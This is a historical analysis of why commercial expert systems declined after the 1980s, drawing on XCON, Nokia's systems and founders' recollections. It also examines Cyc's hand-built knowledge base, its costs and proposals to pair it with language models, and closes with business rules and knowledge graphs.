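Maintaining XCON was almost certainly worth the cost to DEC. Bobrow and colleagues, who wrote their article partly to lower unrealistic expectations of expert systems, called its maintenance costs "still high, but very worthwhile". DEC's customers paid only when their computers were working, so one missing part could delay payment for a whole system. XCON also configured similar orders in similar ways, so DEC could tune its factories to more standardised work.

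The size of the savings is less certain. Teaching notes from the University of Auckland repeat DEC's figure of about $40 million a year and attribute the savings to avoided mistakes, while Middlesex University gives a figure of $25 million. Neither source shows the calculation behind its figure, and DEC had a reason to estimate high because it also sold products for expert systems. Still, the lower estimate is believable. If XCON processed 80,000 orders from 1980 to 1986, it averaged about 11,000 a year. Savings of $25 million would then be roughly $2,200 per order, which is not much for avoiding a delay to an entire computer system.

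XCON's estimated savings of $25 million a year probably exceeded what DEC spent on maintenance staff. The 59 people who maintained all of DEC's internal expert systems would each have had to cost more than $420,000 a year to use up those savings, far more than any likely salary at the time. This comparison leaves out the cost of computers and original development, but it also leaves out any savings from DEC's other expert systems.

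A company that used its system less often could easily lose money on one that worked just as well. Suppose two knowledge engineers and their computers cost $300,000 a year and the system saves $2,000 per use. The company would need 150 uses a year to break even, and at one use a week it would lose almost $200,000 a year. Haigh writes that companies that had bought software to automate expertise found they had to hire new experts to maintain it. Few could afford to do this on DEC's scale, especially as a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages.

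## Was the knowledge problem the cause, or did the companies fail for other reasons?

If bad managers or a recession ruined the expert-systems companies, then better managers or a stronger economy could have revived the approach. But if the companies failed because knowledge cost too much to collect and maintain, their successors would have faced the same expense, and the approach could have ended for good unless somebody found a cheaper way to get the knowledge.

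Even Feigenbaum, the field's leading advocate, was unsure whether the technology itself was at fault. In *Tiger in a Cage* (1993), the abstract of a conference talk, he compared expert systems to a powerful animal that something was holding back. He claimed that they made professional work ten to several hundred times faster, yet most of industry was adopting them slowly and cautiously. "We do not yet understand what the bars of the cage are made of," he wrote. He wondered whether the technology had basic flaws that the best systems did not reveal, or whether it was unusually hard to move from the laboratory into companies.

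### What became of the systems of 1987

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, traced what had happened to commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. He located an important group of them through a telephone survey and gathered detailed information on each. By 1992, companies had abandoned most of these systems or let them fall into disuse, but about a third were still thriving.

Gill found that the short lives of many systems seemed to result mainly from managerial issues: users did not accept the system, the company could not keep its developers, the change from development to maintenance went badly, or the company's priorities shifted. He concluded that poor technical performance and failure to meet economic goals were not the cause.

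Gill's survey counts against the simplest version of the bottleneck argument, that systems failed because people could not get enough knowledge into them. Many of the systems he surveyed had enough knowledge to do their jobs, and companies gave them up anyway. But a system normally had to be working, or close to it, to appear in a catalogue of commercial applications. A project that stalled during the interviews with experts would not have been listed, so the survey can't show how many projects the bottleneck stopped. It also lacks a comparison with ordinary business software, which companies often replace within a few years too.

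Two of the managerial problems Gill identified also have a lot to do with knowledge. Any software project suffers when its developers leave, but an expert system suffers more if they are the only people who know the reasons for its rules. Maintenance was also expensive. Feigenbaum told the Computer History Museum meeting that maintaining XCON cost DEC $2.7 million a year in 1987. Failing to budget for such a cost was a management mistake, but better management would not have eliminated the cost.

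User acceptance is more independent of the knowledge problem. Gill (1996), in *Expert Systems Usage*, found that long-term use was significantly related to how a system changed its users' tasks. For example, loan officers may avoid a program that leaves them only typing in figures and passing on its answer, but may welcome one that checks their work and leaves the decision to them. A system with the same rules and the same cost could therefore succeed in one bank and fail in another, depending on how each bank used it.

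Studies inside single companies give mixed evidence about what managers could do. Yoon, Guimaraes and O'Neal (1995), in *Exploring the factors associated with expert systems success*, used information from 69 project managers at IBM and measured success by user satisfaction, which was higher when developers and shells were better and users were more involved in development. A similar study of 130 systems at the chemical company DuPont found no evidence that management support or problem difficulty mattered. Most of the DuPont systems were very small and had a single developer, so they would have faced few of the costs of large knowledge bases.

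### Eight systems at Nokia

Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, give a closer view of how technical and business problems combined. They had worked on eight systems that Nokia's research centre began between 1986 and 1990, some of which were still in use when they wrote. They describe clear difficulties with five of them:

| System and task | Main difficulties | What happened |
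|---|---|---|
| RFT, designing radio circuits | Design rules hard to collect and update; Lisp required an expensive workstation | Only a pilot as a complete system, but its graphical interface lived on |
| Nokia Planner, planning projects | Users preferred to schedule tasks by hand | Became a graphical planning tool, sold by another company |
| CabCon, configuring cables | Rules did not cover enough types of cable; no graphical interface for correcting the results | Limited, mainly experimental use until 1996 |
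| DXCON, configuring telephone exchanges | Some operations took half an hour | Configured several hundred deliveries, then lost its purpose as that business shrank |
| MATIAS, analysing farm loans | A few thousand rules, hard to check and maintain | Went into regular use at a Finnish bank |

Three of the five had trouble with their rules. RFT's developers found it relatively easy to build a prototype from engineers' design rules, but had trouble keeping the rules up to date. MATIAS's rules were also difficult to maintain, even though most of its knowledge was already in documents about loan policies and regulations and its developers did not have to draw it out of an expert.

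These were among the group's most influential and widely used systems, so the less successful ones may well have had worse problems. But the table also lists an expensive workstation, slow software and a shrinking business, none of which cheaper knowledge would have fixed.

### What the founders blamed

At the Computer History Museum meeting in 2018, Burt Grad repeatedly asked the founders why they had not created a lasting industry. Harmon answered that there had never been enough demand. He recalled that Bill Gates, when asked whether Microsoft would move into AI or expert systems, always replied that the market was too small. Lenat and Friedland rejected Harmon's explanation.

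Lenat thought the tools were too hard to use. He had advised Inference and loved its shell, ART, but said customers usually began by turning off the advanced features because they did not understand them. The small part they used was not enough to make the product pay. Friedland compared this with business software from companies such as SAP. A large customer might spend three or four times as much on installing that software as on buying it, whereas the expert-systems vendors had expected a month's training course to be enough.

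Feigenbaum blamed weak executives. He said AI was little known in the early 1980s, so the companies attracted second- and third-tier managers, and IntelliCorp went through five chief executives. Friedland believed that any of the companies would have survived with a leader as good as Larry Ellison of Oracle.

Allen pointed out that a business has to show there is demand before it can attract talented executives. Herb Schorr, who had worked on expert systems at IBM, described a company he had been associated with for about 30 years. It made a few million dollars a year and its customers liked it, but no talented chief executive was interested in such a small business. Weak leadership was therefore partly a result of the weak market. It probably led some companies to lose their independence, but it does not explain why no others took their place.

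Schorr also suggested that the technology was premature. Programmers had gone through intermediate steps between machine code and Fortran, an early high-level language, and he thought expert systems needed a similar period of development. Lenat's view was similar. Better tools could have made rules easier to enter and test, but somebody would still have had to find out what the rules were.

### Tools or solutions?

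Allen and Reid Smith argued that the vendors had sold general tools when customers wanted solutions to particular problems. Brian McCune said that a typical chief executive wanted to recover the whole cost within a year, and he doubted that the industry had ever calculated this for its clients. Denny Brown replied that Teknowledge had. It was building a program for General Motors' finance company to detect fraud and mismanagement at car dealerships when one dealer's bankruptcy cost the client $8 million. When the team ran an unfinished version on the dealer's earlier accounts, it detected the problem in records from well before the bankruptcy. But Brown added that such projects had required Stanford graduates with master's degrees in AI, and that getting the knowledge was difficult.

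Selling ready-made expert systems was also difficult. Cutter Information Corp. reported in 1990 that the early vendors had failed, although Syntelligence was still trying. Feigenbaum's notes for the museum meeting suggest that they failed because broad systems were not powerful enough to be useful, while narrow ones had too few users. Each narrow system needed its own rules, so this explanation also involves the cost of acquiring knowledge.

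Even Teknowledge, a leading vendor, seems to have struggled with that cost. Curt Monash, who followed the industry as an analyst, recalls on Software Memories that the company's standard demonstration was a program that used about 40 rules to choose a wine for a meal. When he suggested a more serious demonstration, the company said it did not have the resources.

### Why did relational databases succeed?

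In Communications of the ACM, Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. He notes that both started as bold ideas that many people considered impractical. Researchers then built impressive prototypes, and start-ups with close ties to universities sold the results. The database companies made their big advance in the mid-1980s, during the expert-systems boom, and their products became standard for storing corporate data.

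The comparison with database companies makes it hard to blame academic founders or venture capital, since those companies had both. It also weakens the argument about executives. Haigh told the museum meeting that someone would have become a billionaire from relational databases even if Ellison hadn't. Friedland objected that most young technology companies disappear, and that only one of the four leading biotechnology companies of the period had survived. Grad answered that in other parts of the software business, the market had grown enormously even when individual companies vanished. It is therefore less surprising that particular expert-systems vendors failed than that no successful ones replaced them.

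Databases and expert system shells both came empty. Database buyers usually had the contents already, in the form of customer records, orders and invoices, and a clerk could enter new ones. Shell buyers needed an expert's time and a knowledge engineer to produce the contents. McCune also pointed out that databases replaced systems that every company already had. Expert systems were a long way from doing that, so vendors first had to persuade customers that they needed one.

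This second difference supports Harmon's view that demand was weak, but demand also depends on cost. At XCON's rate of development, 1,000 rules would take about 19 person-years, or $1.9 million if a person-year costs $100,000. A system that saves $200,000 a year would take nine and a half years to pay for itself, even without maintenance, and McCune's typical chief executive would refuse it. If the rules cost a tenth as much, it would pay for itself in less than a year. Banks later spent heavily on "business rules" that their staff could take from existing manuals, which suggests that more customers wanted rules when the knowledge was easier to get.

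Brown said databases also had the advantage of a common query language, SQL. Expert-systems tools had no equivalent. McCune thought the 1980s were too early for such a standard, because standards come after an industry is successful enough that its products need to work together. Fritz Kunze added that Common Lisp had made very little difference to the market. The lack of a standard was probably more a consequence of the industry's weakness than a cause of it.

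### Personal computers and mainframes

Harmon had a second argument against blaming the academics. The companies that sold tools for personal computers and for mainframes did not have academic founders, he said, yet "the whole market faded at about the same time". VP-Expert, the most popular PC shell, cost $249, while Harmon's 1989 estimates for mainframe tools work out at about $93,000 each. If products so different in price and hardware all lost their markets, the main cause was probably something they shared, and all of them required the customer to supply the knowledge.

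Harmon's own figures from the time complicate the argument. He estimated in Cutter Information Corp.'s newsletter that income from small PC and Macintosh tools fell from $11 million in 1988 to $6.5 million in 1989, while income from mainframe tools doubled. The two markets did not decline together that year, though they may have over a longer period.

The growth in mainframe tools was largely due to integration, or connecting expert systems to the databases and other programs companies already used. Corporations were choosing one vendor whose product ran on both their mainframes and their PCs. To Harmon's surprise, this made Aion, the leading mainframe vendor, the biggest seller of mid-sized tools as well. Texas Instruments sold its own PC shell but was teaching its employees to use Aion's.

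Poor integration was a separate obstacle. A system with perfect rules is of little use if somebody has to retype every order from the company's main database. Nurminen and colleagues cite a 1992 survey in which users of shells ranked database links and the ability to embed the shell in other software among the most important features. Schorr said at the Computer History Museum meeting that the small company he was involved with still had trouble connecting its product to its customers' main software.

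The people who ran companies' main computer systems were often reluctant to help. Feigenbaum recalled trying to move IntelliCorp's software out of the research group at the oil company Shell and into everyday use. The information-systems staff thought he was crazy to want Lisp on their machine. He said such departments avoided anything new because a breakdown could cost the company $100 million in a day and the staff feared for their jobs.

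Vendors could overcome this obstacle more easily than the cost of knowledge, as Aion's sales suggest. But once an inference engine was part of a company's other software, a database vendor could supply it too. Feigenbaum recalled that some Oracle employees attended one of his day-long tutorials in the mid-1980s. By the afternoon coffee break, they had decided that they could put the same thing in Oracle's own product and did not need the expert-systems companies.

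### Did the approach just need better conditions?

Japan offers a partial test of whether cautious organisations were the main problem. Stanford University News Service quoted Feigenbaum as saying that companies there seemed to face few barriers and would "just do it without endless analysis and discussion". One of them, Sekisui, invested about $3.5 million and estimated that it was saving about $8 million a year. Yet Sato, the head of Fujitsu's laboratories, had found the knowledge too hard to get. These two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that willing companies still ran into the knowledge problem.

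A recession is a poor explanation for a decline that lasted decades. At the museum meeting, the historian David Grier wondered whether companies had tried expert systems out of curiosity and dropped them when money became tight in the early 1990s. That may have hastened the decline, but funding for capturing employees' knowledge returned in the second half of the decade under the name "knowledge management". Friedland's company in this field, Introspect Software, was about to go public at a valuation of $500 million when the technology market crashed in 2000.

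Friedland was unsure whether the crash had ended that boom or whether customers had decided to do the work themselves. Smith, who had run knowledge management at Schlumberger, said that tools as specialised as Introspect's had not caught on. He said people had instead continued to pass their knowledge on to one another, using ordinary software for sharing documents and making calls. His company still wanted to preserve its experts' knowledge, but it had found a way to do so without turning it into rules.

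## Did Cyc show what a far larger hand-built knowledge base could do?

Another explanation for the failure of expert systems is that they contained too little knowledge. Doug Lenat liked to tell a story about a medical program that diagnosed his rusty car with measles because he had reported reddish spots. The program had no rule that cars don't catch diseases, since no doctor would think to mention it. If expert systems were brittle because they lacked common sense, the remedy was to add it. Cyc was the most direct test of this idea. Lenat began the project at the research consortium MCC in 1984 and moved it to his own company, Cycorp, at the end of 1994, according to the biography in Lenat (2018), *Why AI is only Half the Answer*.

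Lenat predicted that people would have to enter knowledge by hand only at first. In one of his early test passages, Napoleon died in 1821 and Wellington was greatly saddened. A program cannot make sense of this without some knowledge of war, death and why a man might grieve for an enemy. Once Cyc had enough knowledge of this kind, Lenat expected it to learn the rest by reading books and newspapers, and later by running its own experiments, which would have removed the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

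### How Cyc represents common sense

Cyc began with if-then rules like those of other expert systems. By the late 1980s Lenat's team had replaced them with a logical language called CycL, which could express more complicated statements, such as one person's beliefs about another person's plans. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the example "People love their children", which in logic becomes:

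(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

This means that for every x and y, if x is a person and x is the parent of y, then x loves y.

To decide whether a man who sees his daughter take her first step is smiling, Cyc assumes that he is not and looks for a contradiction. A daughter is a child, and people love their children, so he loves her. A first step is a significant accomplishment, and he knows about it because he saw it. People are happy when someone they love accomplishes something significant, and they smile when they are happy. He must therefore be smiling, which contradicts the assumption. Each step follows logically, but statements like "people love their children" are only usually true, so Lenat and Marcus call the result a strong argument and not a proof.

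Cyc's staff found many of these statements by looking for things that writers leave out. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", readers know that "its" refers to the horse. If "roof" replaces "head", they know that "its" refers to the barn. From this pair, staff could extract the facts that horses have heads and that barns have roofs but no heads. They would then generalise the first fact to animals and add others, such as that two animals don't share a head.

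With millions of such statements, some were bound to conflict. Cyc therefore assigns each one to a context, which its builders call a microtheory. Cyc can name several Jedi in the *Star Wars* context but answers that there are none in the real-world context. Contexts can also inherit from one another, so a fact about hockey in general applies to Canadian professional hockey without anyone entering it again. When a new statement contradicts an old one, a software tool alerts the person entering it, who may find that the two were true in different years and belong in different contexts. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts.

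The size of the knowledge base and the richness of the language made reasoning slow. Cyc's general reasoning method could in principle work on any problem, but it was almost useless in practice. Lenat and Marcus report that it ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row, and that the team eventually switched the method off. By then Cyc relied on more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs, such as one for balancing chemical equations.

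When Cyc was too slow in a new field, the team showed human experts Cyc's chain of reasoning and asked how they avoided so many steps. The answers often led to another specialised program. Cyc's builders still had to interview experts, now about how to reason as well as what to know. This fits poorly with Feigenbaum's knowledge principle, because adding knowledge had created a new need for better reasoning.

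### How much work did it take?

In 1985, Lenat planned to encode one encyclopedia article of each of about 400 kinds, then use these as models for 30,000 more. Most articles were a single paragraph, which took about a day to encode. He estimated that the work would take 150 person-years in total. Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, instead gives Lenat's estimate as about 2,000 person-years, the same amount that Lenat and Marcus say the project had used by 2023.

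| Date | Assertions in Cyc | What Lenat expected or planned |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | work just begun | 30,000 encyclopedia articles encoded by 1993 |
| About 1990 | 1 million | learning by reading from about 1995 |
| 1995 | 1 million, re-entered in a new language | learning by reading within ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million | 100 million assertions by 2007, with the public's help |
| 2015 | 15 million | 95 per cent of the knowledge needed to start learning already entered |
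| 2017 | 24.5 million | more work for paying customers |
| About 2022 | 30 million | help from language models in translating English |

Haigh also writes that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC. These figures are almost certainly too high for Cyc alone and probably describe the whole consortium. At $40 million to $50 million a year, $500 million would have been MCC's entire income for 10 to 12 years. And 400 people working on Cyc for its ten years at MCC would have put in 4,000 person-years, twice the total for the project's first four decades. Lenat and Marcus describe Cyc as a 50-person project, which over 40 years comes to the same total of 2,000 person-years. In *Cyc*, a critical history of the project, Yuxi Liu puts the cost over 40 years at $200 million, or $100,000 per person-year.

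Cyc's 30 million assertions divided by 2,000 person-years of work is 15,000 per person-year, or one every eight minutes in a 2,000-hour work year. XCON gained about 50 rules per person-year, so Cyc's staff appear to have worked 300 times as fast.

This comparison is only a rough guide, because an XCON rule and a Cyc assertion can be very different. "Barns have roofs" takes much less work than a rule about connecting disk drives. Around 1990 Cyc's team estimated that a single rule took about 80 minutes, including testing and correction, which is ten times the overall average. The 2,000 person-years also include programmers' work on the specialised reasoning programs. Assertions seem to have taken much less work after about 2015, possibly because more of them came from customers' own documents and databases.

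The number of assertions is also a poor measure of how much Cyc can work out. Recording that a moose is not a mouse, and doing the same for every other pair among 10,000 kinds of living things, would take about 50 million statements. Cyc's team instead gave it the standard biological classification and one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one contains the other. Cyc can work out the separate statements from these.

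Cycorp could not have sped up the work by hiring more people. Lenat and Marcus report that when the company tried larger teams, total output generally fell because the work became less coherent and there were more layers of management.

### What did customers use it for?

The CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic asked for Cyc's help with preventing terrorism, detecting insider trading and streamlining databases, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*. The Cleveland Clinic project, one of the few with published details, was meant to help researchers find patients for studies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives the sample request "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a type of heart surgery). Cyc suggested possible meanings for parts of the request, the researcher chose among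 them, and Cyc then searched the clinic's records and explained why each patient matched.

The clinic's project is also the best evidence that a large knowledge base can be reused. Lenat said in 2019 that his team had added about 120,000 assertions for the project, but that 95 per cent of the assertions Cyc used to answer the queries were already there. If so, Cyc had partly solved the problem of having to start again in each new field, which raised the cost of ordinary expert systems. But the figure is Lenat's own, and it does not show that the older assertions were necessary, because a system built only for heart surgery might have found the same patients with far fewer assertions.

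In another project with the clinic, Cyc looked for explanations of statistical links between patients' genetic mutations and their diseases. Many of these links were coincidences. Cyc tried to connect each mutation to the disease through a chain of biological causes, and such a chain often implied something else researchers could check, such as a slightly raised level of vitamin D. Lenat and Marcus say that this was far faster than having Cyc search for causes with no link to start from, but they do not report how many of its explanations proved correct.

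Cyc's commercial work was more ordinary than its aims. Lenat told the Computer History Museum meeting that Cycorp was in effect an expert-systems company, and the last large one left. It had outlasted its rivals, apparently at a profit, but its customers were paying for help with specific tasks.

### What did outsiders find?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist sympathetic to the use of logic in AI, wrote with Ernest Davis in 2015 that outsiders could hardly tell what Cyc had achieved. Several organisations had evaluated it privately, but nobody had published a systematic assessment of what it contained or could do. Davis added a year later that most AI researchers considered it an elaborate failure. He suggested that Cycorp choose a task Cyc clearly excelled at and demonstrate it, as IBM had done when its Watson program won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

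Cycorp released a free subset of Cyc called OpenCyc in the early 2000s and a larger version for research. It withdrew OpenCyc in 2017 and the research version around 2019. In 2010, a group studying the research version reported that a trained specialist could need several minutes just to choose the right context for a statement.

In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (Wolfram, 2023), the software developer Stephen Wolfram, who had known Lenat for decades, calls Cyc a magnificent experiment but says he never managed to use it. Marcus's obituary, *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, quotes a more positive judgement from a researcher whose group had used Cyc's representations for decades. The researcher argued that companies now had larger knowledge bases, but that Cyc could still express a wider range of human thoughts. That range is an achievement, but it does not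 show that Cyc could do anything useful with those thoughts.

*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc had little influence on AI research partly because it was closed. That is plausible, but being closed cannot explain why Cyc did not learn by reading, because Cycorp's own staff had full access to it.

### Did Cyc start learning by reading?

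Cyc never became able to learn from ordinary text without people checking the results. Lenat told MIT Technology Review in 2016 that Cyc was more or less done and that most of what remained to be added was specialised knowledge. Yet in 2023 Lenat and Marcus wrote that staff still checked every new assertion by hand. They also conceded that Cyc often didn't understand English well enough, and certainly not as well as the chatbots of the time.

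Software did take over some of the work. In 2006 Cycorp described a system that searched for facts, translated them into CycL and checked them against what Cyc already contained. Human reviewers judged about half of the resulting sentences correct. In 2009 outside researchers used Wikipedia to enlarge the common-sense part of the research version by about 30 per cent. But neither project led to the process Lenat had predicted, which would speed up by itself as the knowledge base grew.

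Lenat died in 2023. Cycorp was still advertising its software in 2025 but did not answer an outside researcher's questions about its leadership, the size of its knowledge base and any results on public tests.

### Combining Cyc with language models

In their 2023 paper, published weeks before Lenat's death, Lenat and Marcus argued that Cyc and language models could make up for each other's weaknesses. Language models could discuss almost anything, but they invented facts and could not reliably explain their answers. Cyc could trace each conclusion back to the assertions behind it, but it struggled with ordinary English. They proposed five ways to combine them:

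- Cyc could check a language model's answers and reject false ones.
- It could generate millions or billions of common-sense statements that people rarely write down, such as that people believe cats can breathe, for use in training language models.
- Language models could translate English into CycL, giving Cyc new assertions to check and store.
- Cyc could work out the consequences of what a user and a language model had said, and add them to the conversation.
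- It could supply the reasons and sources for an answer, which matters in fields like medicine.

The translation proposal came closest to Lenat's original goal, and it was the only one that the paper reported testing with a language model. The Cyc team asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to translate a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in the French capital on a certain day in September 2022. The result looked right at first, but it had the date touching the object and left out "you". Lenat and Marcus thought that repairing this attempt might still be easier for Cyc than translating the English from scratch.

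Lenat and Marcus also had a good idea for improving the translations from English into CycL. Cyc could already turn its assertions into passable English, so it could generate any number of English sentences paired with correct CycL for training a language model. But the sentences would be stilted, and a model trained on them might still translate newspaper text poorly. Some of the other proposals depended on the ability to interpret ordinary English, which Cyc lacked. For example, Cyc would have to interpret a language model's training text before it could filter out false statements, and they acknowledged that this would require better language understanding.

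The paper does not compare a combined system with a language model alone, so it argues for an experiment but does not show that the combination works. Some of its examples of chatbot mistakes also date quickly, such as a chatbot's failure to say whether Romeo dies in *Romeo and Juliet*. The need for answers that people can check will last longer, but a smaller, more specialised knowledge base might meet it.

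The proposal also reversed Lenat's original prediction that hand-entered common sense would make reading possible. He now hoped that a program with no such knowledge would read for Cyc.

### Two lessons about how machine intelligence might grow

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI system could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. In "I Heart Cyc", an essay included in the published version of the debate, Hanson agreed with Lenat that machines mainly lacked a large stock of knowledge. If so, machine intelligence would probably grow gradually, with many groups contributing, because no single design could make up for the missing content.

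Yudkowsky thought Lenat had wasted his time on Cyc. He was more interested in EURISKO, an earlier program of Lenat's that looked for new rules of thumb, including rules for finding better rules. He argued that a symbol such as "loves" means something to the person who types it but not to a program that can only connect it to other symbols. He thought progress depended on insights into how to build a mind, and that a project with those insights might advance very suddenly.

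Cyc's record does not settle this disagreement. Hanson could be right that intelligence requires a vast amount of knowledge even if typing it in is a poor way to supply it. Yudkowsky's objection would explain why Cyc did not learn by reading, but so would a shortage of assertions.

### How much can one project refute?

Lenat's estimates of how much knowledge Cyc needed varied, so how far it fell short depends on which estimate is used. Around 1990 he believed that a million assertions covered 0.1 per cent of common sense and that Cyc would need 10 to 50 per cent before it could learn by reading. That implies 100 million to 500 million assertions, far more than the 30 million Cyc reached. But he was also quoted in 1991 as expecting the change at about 10 million facts, and in 2015 he claimed to be 95 per cent of the way there with 15 million, which implies a threshold of just under 16 million.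 Cyc passed both of these lower thresholds without the predicted result.

Cyc was still 70 million assertions short of the estimated 100 million, so a defender could argue that it was too small to test the approach. At Cyc's average rate, adding the rest would take about 4,700 person-years, or more than 90 years for a team of 50. That makes the approach impractical, though not necessarily impossible, unless somebody finds a much faster way to enter knowledge. Cycorp tried to recruit the public with an online game in which players judged whether statements were true, but the knowledge base never grew at anything like the rate Lenat had forecast.

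Liu concludes that Cyc failed and still shows no evidence of general intelligence. This is a fair verdict on Lenat's main prediction despite Cycorp's secrecy, because a program that could turn ordinary text into reliable knowledge would have been worth far more than one that searched patient records, and the company had a strong reason to sell it. The secrecy is more of a problem for judging Cyc's practical work, since customers may have had good results they never published.

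Cyc weakens the claim that expert systems failed only because they contained too little knowledge. It had nearly 5,000 times as many assertions as XCON had rules in 1987, yet after four decades people still had to supply and check its knowledge. But one project cannot show that every large hand-built knowledge base would fail. Cyc had one dominant leader, one family of languages and little outside criticism, and a more open project might have found its mistakes sooner.

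## Has hand-built knowledge regained a central role since?

Cyc aimed at general intelligence, but most people who kept writing rules after the boom just wanted their systems to do a particular job. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 expert systems in use, and 97 per cent of the papers had appeared since 1986. Companies were therefore still reporting working systems while many vendors were failing.

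The true number was probably much higher, since few companies publish papers about their software. Harmon had counted several thousand systems by 1990, most of them small. But the 440 may not all have been in use at the same time. Gill found that only about a third of the systems in a 1987 catalogue were thriving five years later. At that rate, about 150 of the 440 would still have been thriving five years after being written about. Coakes, Merchant and Lehaney (1997) surveyed British organisations for *The use of expert systems in business transformation* and found very little use of expert systems, often in routine roles.

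Reid Smith, who had spent 30 years on the programme committee of IAAI, a conference for AI applications in real use, had a good explanation for why people stopped hearing about expert systems. He told the Computer History Museum meeting that authors gave them less and less space because everybody used the technique and it was "no longer innovative". He compared this to the way authors don't mention that they wrote a program in Fortran.

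If Smith is right, people stopped writing about the approach because it succeeded. But people also stop writing about a technique when they stop using it, so the lack of writing alone doesn't prove that the approach succeeded.

### Where the rules went

Many of the rules went into business-rules software. Harmon told the Computer History Museum meeting that the old vendors spent the 1990s looking for a new line of work, and that several of them, or their new owners, settled on business rules. There were big conferences on the subject from about 2008 to 2010. Companies that sold flowcharting tools for business processes then bought several of the vendors.

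A bank might send a loan application to a supervisor if the applicant's debts exceed 40 per cent of income. If the bank stores this rule separately and an inference engine applies it, an employee can change the 40 to 35 without touching the rest of the loan program. Explicit rules had this advantage over the payroll program of the 1980s.

Tax software similarly asks about a person's income and family and applies the tax rules to the answers. Hospital software warns a doctor who prescribes two drugs that interact dangerously. Hand-written rules probably lasted in these fields because developers can take them from a statute or a drug reference, as banks take theirs from manuals.

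Senator writes that Oracle and other database systems also added rule processing as a feature, because large companies already kept their transactions there. For example, several employees may handle an airline reservation over a few days, and the database tracks it throughout. A separate expert system would have had to exchange information with the database at every step.

Nobody at the museum meeting could say how large this business was. When Burt Grad asked, Harmon said there was demand for rules but gave no figure. Feigenbaum had once searched Google for "business rules" and got 180,000 results. During the session, Friedland searched for "assistants" in Android's app store and stopped counting at 400, including a guide to an airline's website and advice for players of a tank game. These counts give some idea of how widespread such programs were, but an app called an assistant may not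 contain any rules.

Some projects continued to write rules that nobody could copy from a manual. The painter Harold Cohen began a program called AARON in 1973 and, Feigenbaum recalled, eventually gave it 15,000 rules for making pictures, all from his own head, so he was both the expert and the knowledge engineer. Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes cameras for self-driving cars, spent much more on its rules. Feigenbaum said its chief executive did not consider cameras safe enough without a rule-based system, and claimed to have 600 people writing rules, with plans for 1,000. At $100,000 a person, 600 rule writers would cost $60 million a year, so some customers were still willing to pay for hand-built knowledge in 2018.

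Rules could be very valuable inside a larger system. At the Computer History Museum meeting, McCune described a 1989 discussion over whether to end military funding for AI. Defenders of the funding argued that one logistics application had saved the Defense Department enough to pay for 25 years of AI. The claim is second-hand and came from people who wanted the money to continue, but it helps explain why such work went on. Feigenbaum said that rule-based systems were still used inside ordinary computing, though "not the full expert system".

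### Did researchers keep working on them?

An approach can be useful in thousands of companies without being central to AI. In research, expert systems lost ground quickly. Haigh's chart in Communications of the ACM, based on Google's collection of English-language books, shows that by 2010 mentions of AI had fallen to less than a third of their peak and were still falling, and that mentions of expert systems fell faster. The Turing Award, computing's highest honour, went to Feigenbaum and the speech researcher Raj Reddy in 1994, but none of the next sixteen awards went to anyone in AI.

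Teaching changed more slowly. The model computer-science curriculum of 1991 included AI and robotics for every student, though only for nine lecture hours. Haigh, who studied at the University of Manchester in the early 1990s, remembers practising mostly symbolic methods and expert systems there.

Conference papers allow a better test of Smith's explanation, because research and applications were presented at separate meetings. Senator counted words in the titles of papers at IAAI, which until 1997 accepted only applications in real use.

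| Year | IAAI papers | "Expert" in title | "Knowledge" in title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| 1990 | 22 | 7 | 3 |
| 1991 | 21 | 8 | 4 |
| 1992 | 19 | 1 | 7 |
| 1993 | 16 | 5 | 6 |
| 1994 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| 1995 | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| 1996 | 18 | 4 | 1 |

The share of the titles containing "expert" fell from 25 per cent in the first five years to 20 per cent in the last three, a drop too small to call a collapse with so few titles. Meanwhile, expert systems disappeared from the titles at AAAI, the main American research conference, where eight papers had used "expert" in 1980 and nine in 1982. Researchers seem to have moved on to other topics while other people were still building and using expert systems. This supports Smith's view that the technique had become ordinary, but it also means the technique had lost its central role in AI.

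Titles are an imperfect measure. Feigenbaum's own laboratory began to say "knowledge-based systems" in the 1980s, so counting titles that contain "expert" misses some of this work. Other authors kept the old name for different methods. In *Expert system methodologies and applications*, Liao reviewed 166 articles from 1995 to 2004 and sorted them into eleven categories, including neural networks. The journal *Expert Systems with Applications* still exists, but its articles are not necessarily about systems like MYCIN.

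No correction of this kind could close the gap with language models. Senator found the phrase "large language model" or its abbreviation in two AAAI titles in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. AAAI is much bigger than it was in the 1980s, so these numbers exaggerate the difference in researchers' interest. But IAAI had only nine papers describing applications in real use in 2025, and four of them mentioned language models in their titles.

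Investment has followed the same pattern. Senator cites an estimate by Stanford's AI Index that companies invested more than $252 billion in AI in 2024, and he attributes the boom mostly to language models and related models for tasks such as vision. The total covers every kind of AI, and he does not say how much of it paid for hand-built knowledge.

### Knowledge graphs

The largest collections of explicit knowledge today are knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, such as "Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw" and "Warsaw, capital of, Poland". A program can follow both links to work out that Curie was born in the capital of Poland. But knowledge graphs usually contain few rules like MYCIN's for drawing conclusions about a new case.

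Knowledge graphs grew so large because nobody had to interview experts to fill them. Freebase, which Google bought in 2010, combined volunteers' entries with facts from sources such as Wikipedia. Google drew on it for its Knowledge Graph, which supplies the facts shown beside search results. Wikidata, run by the foundation behind Wikipedia, relies on volunteers and programs that import facts in bulk.

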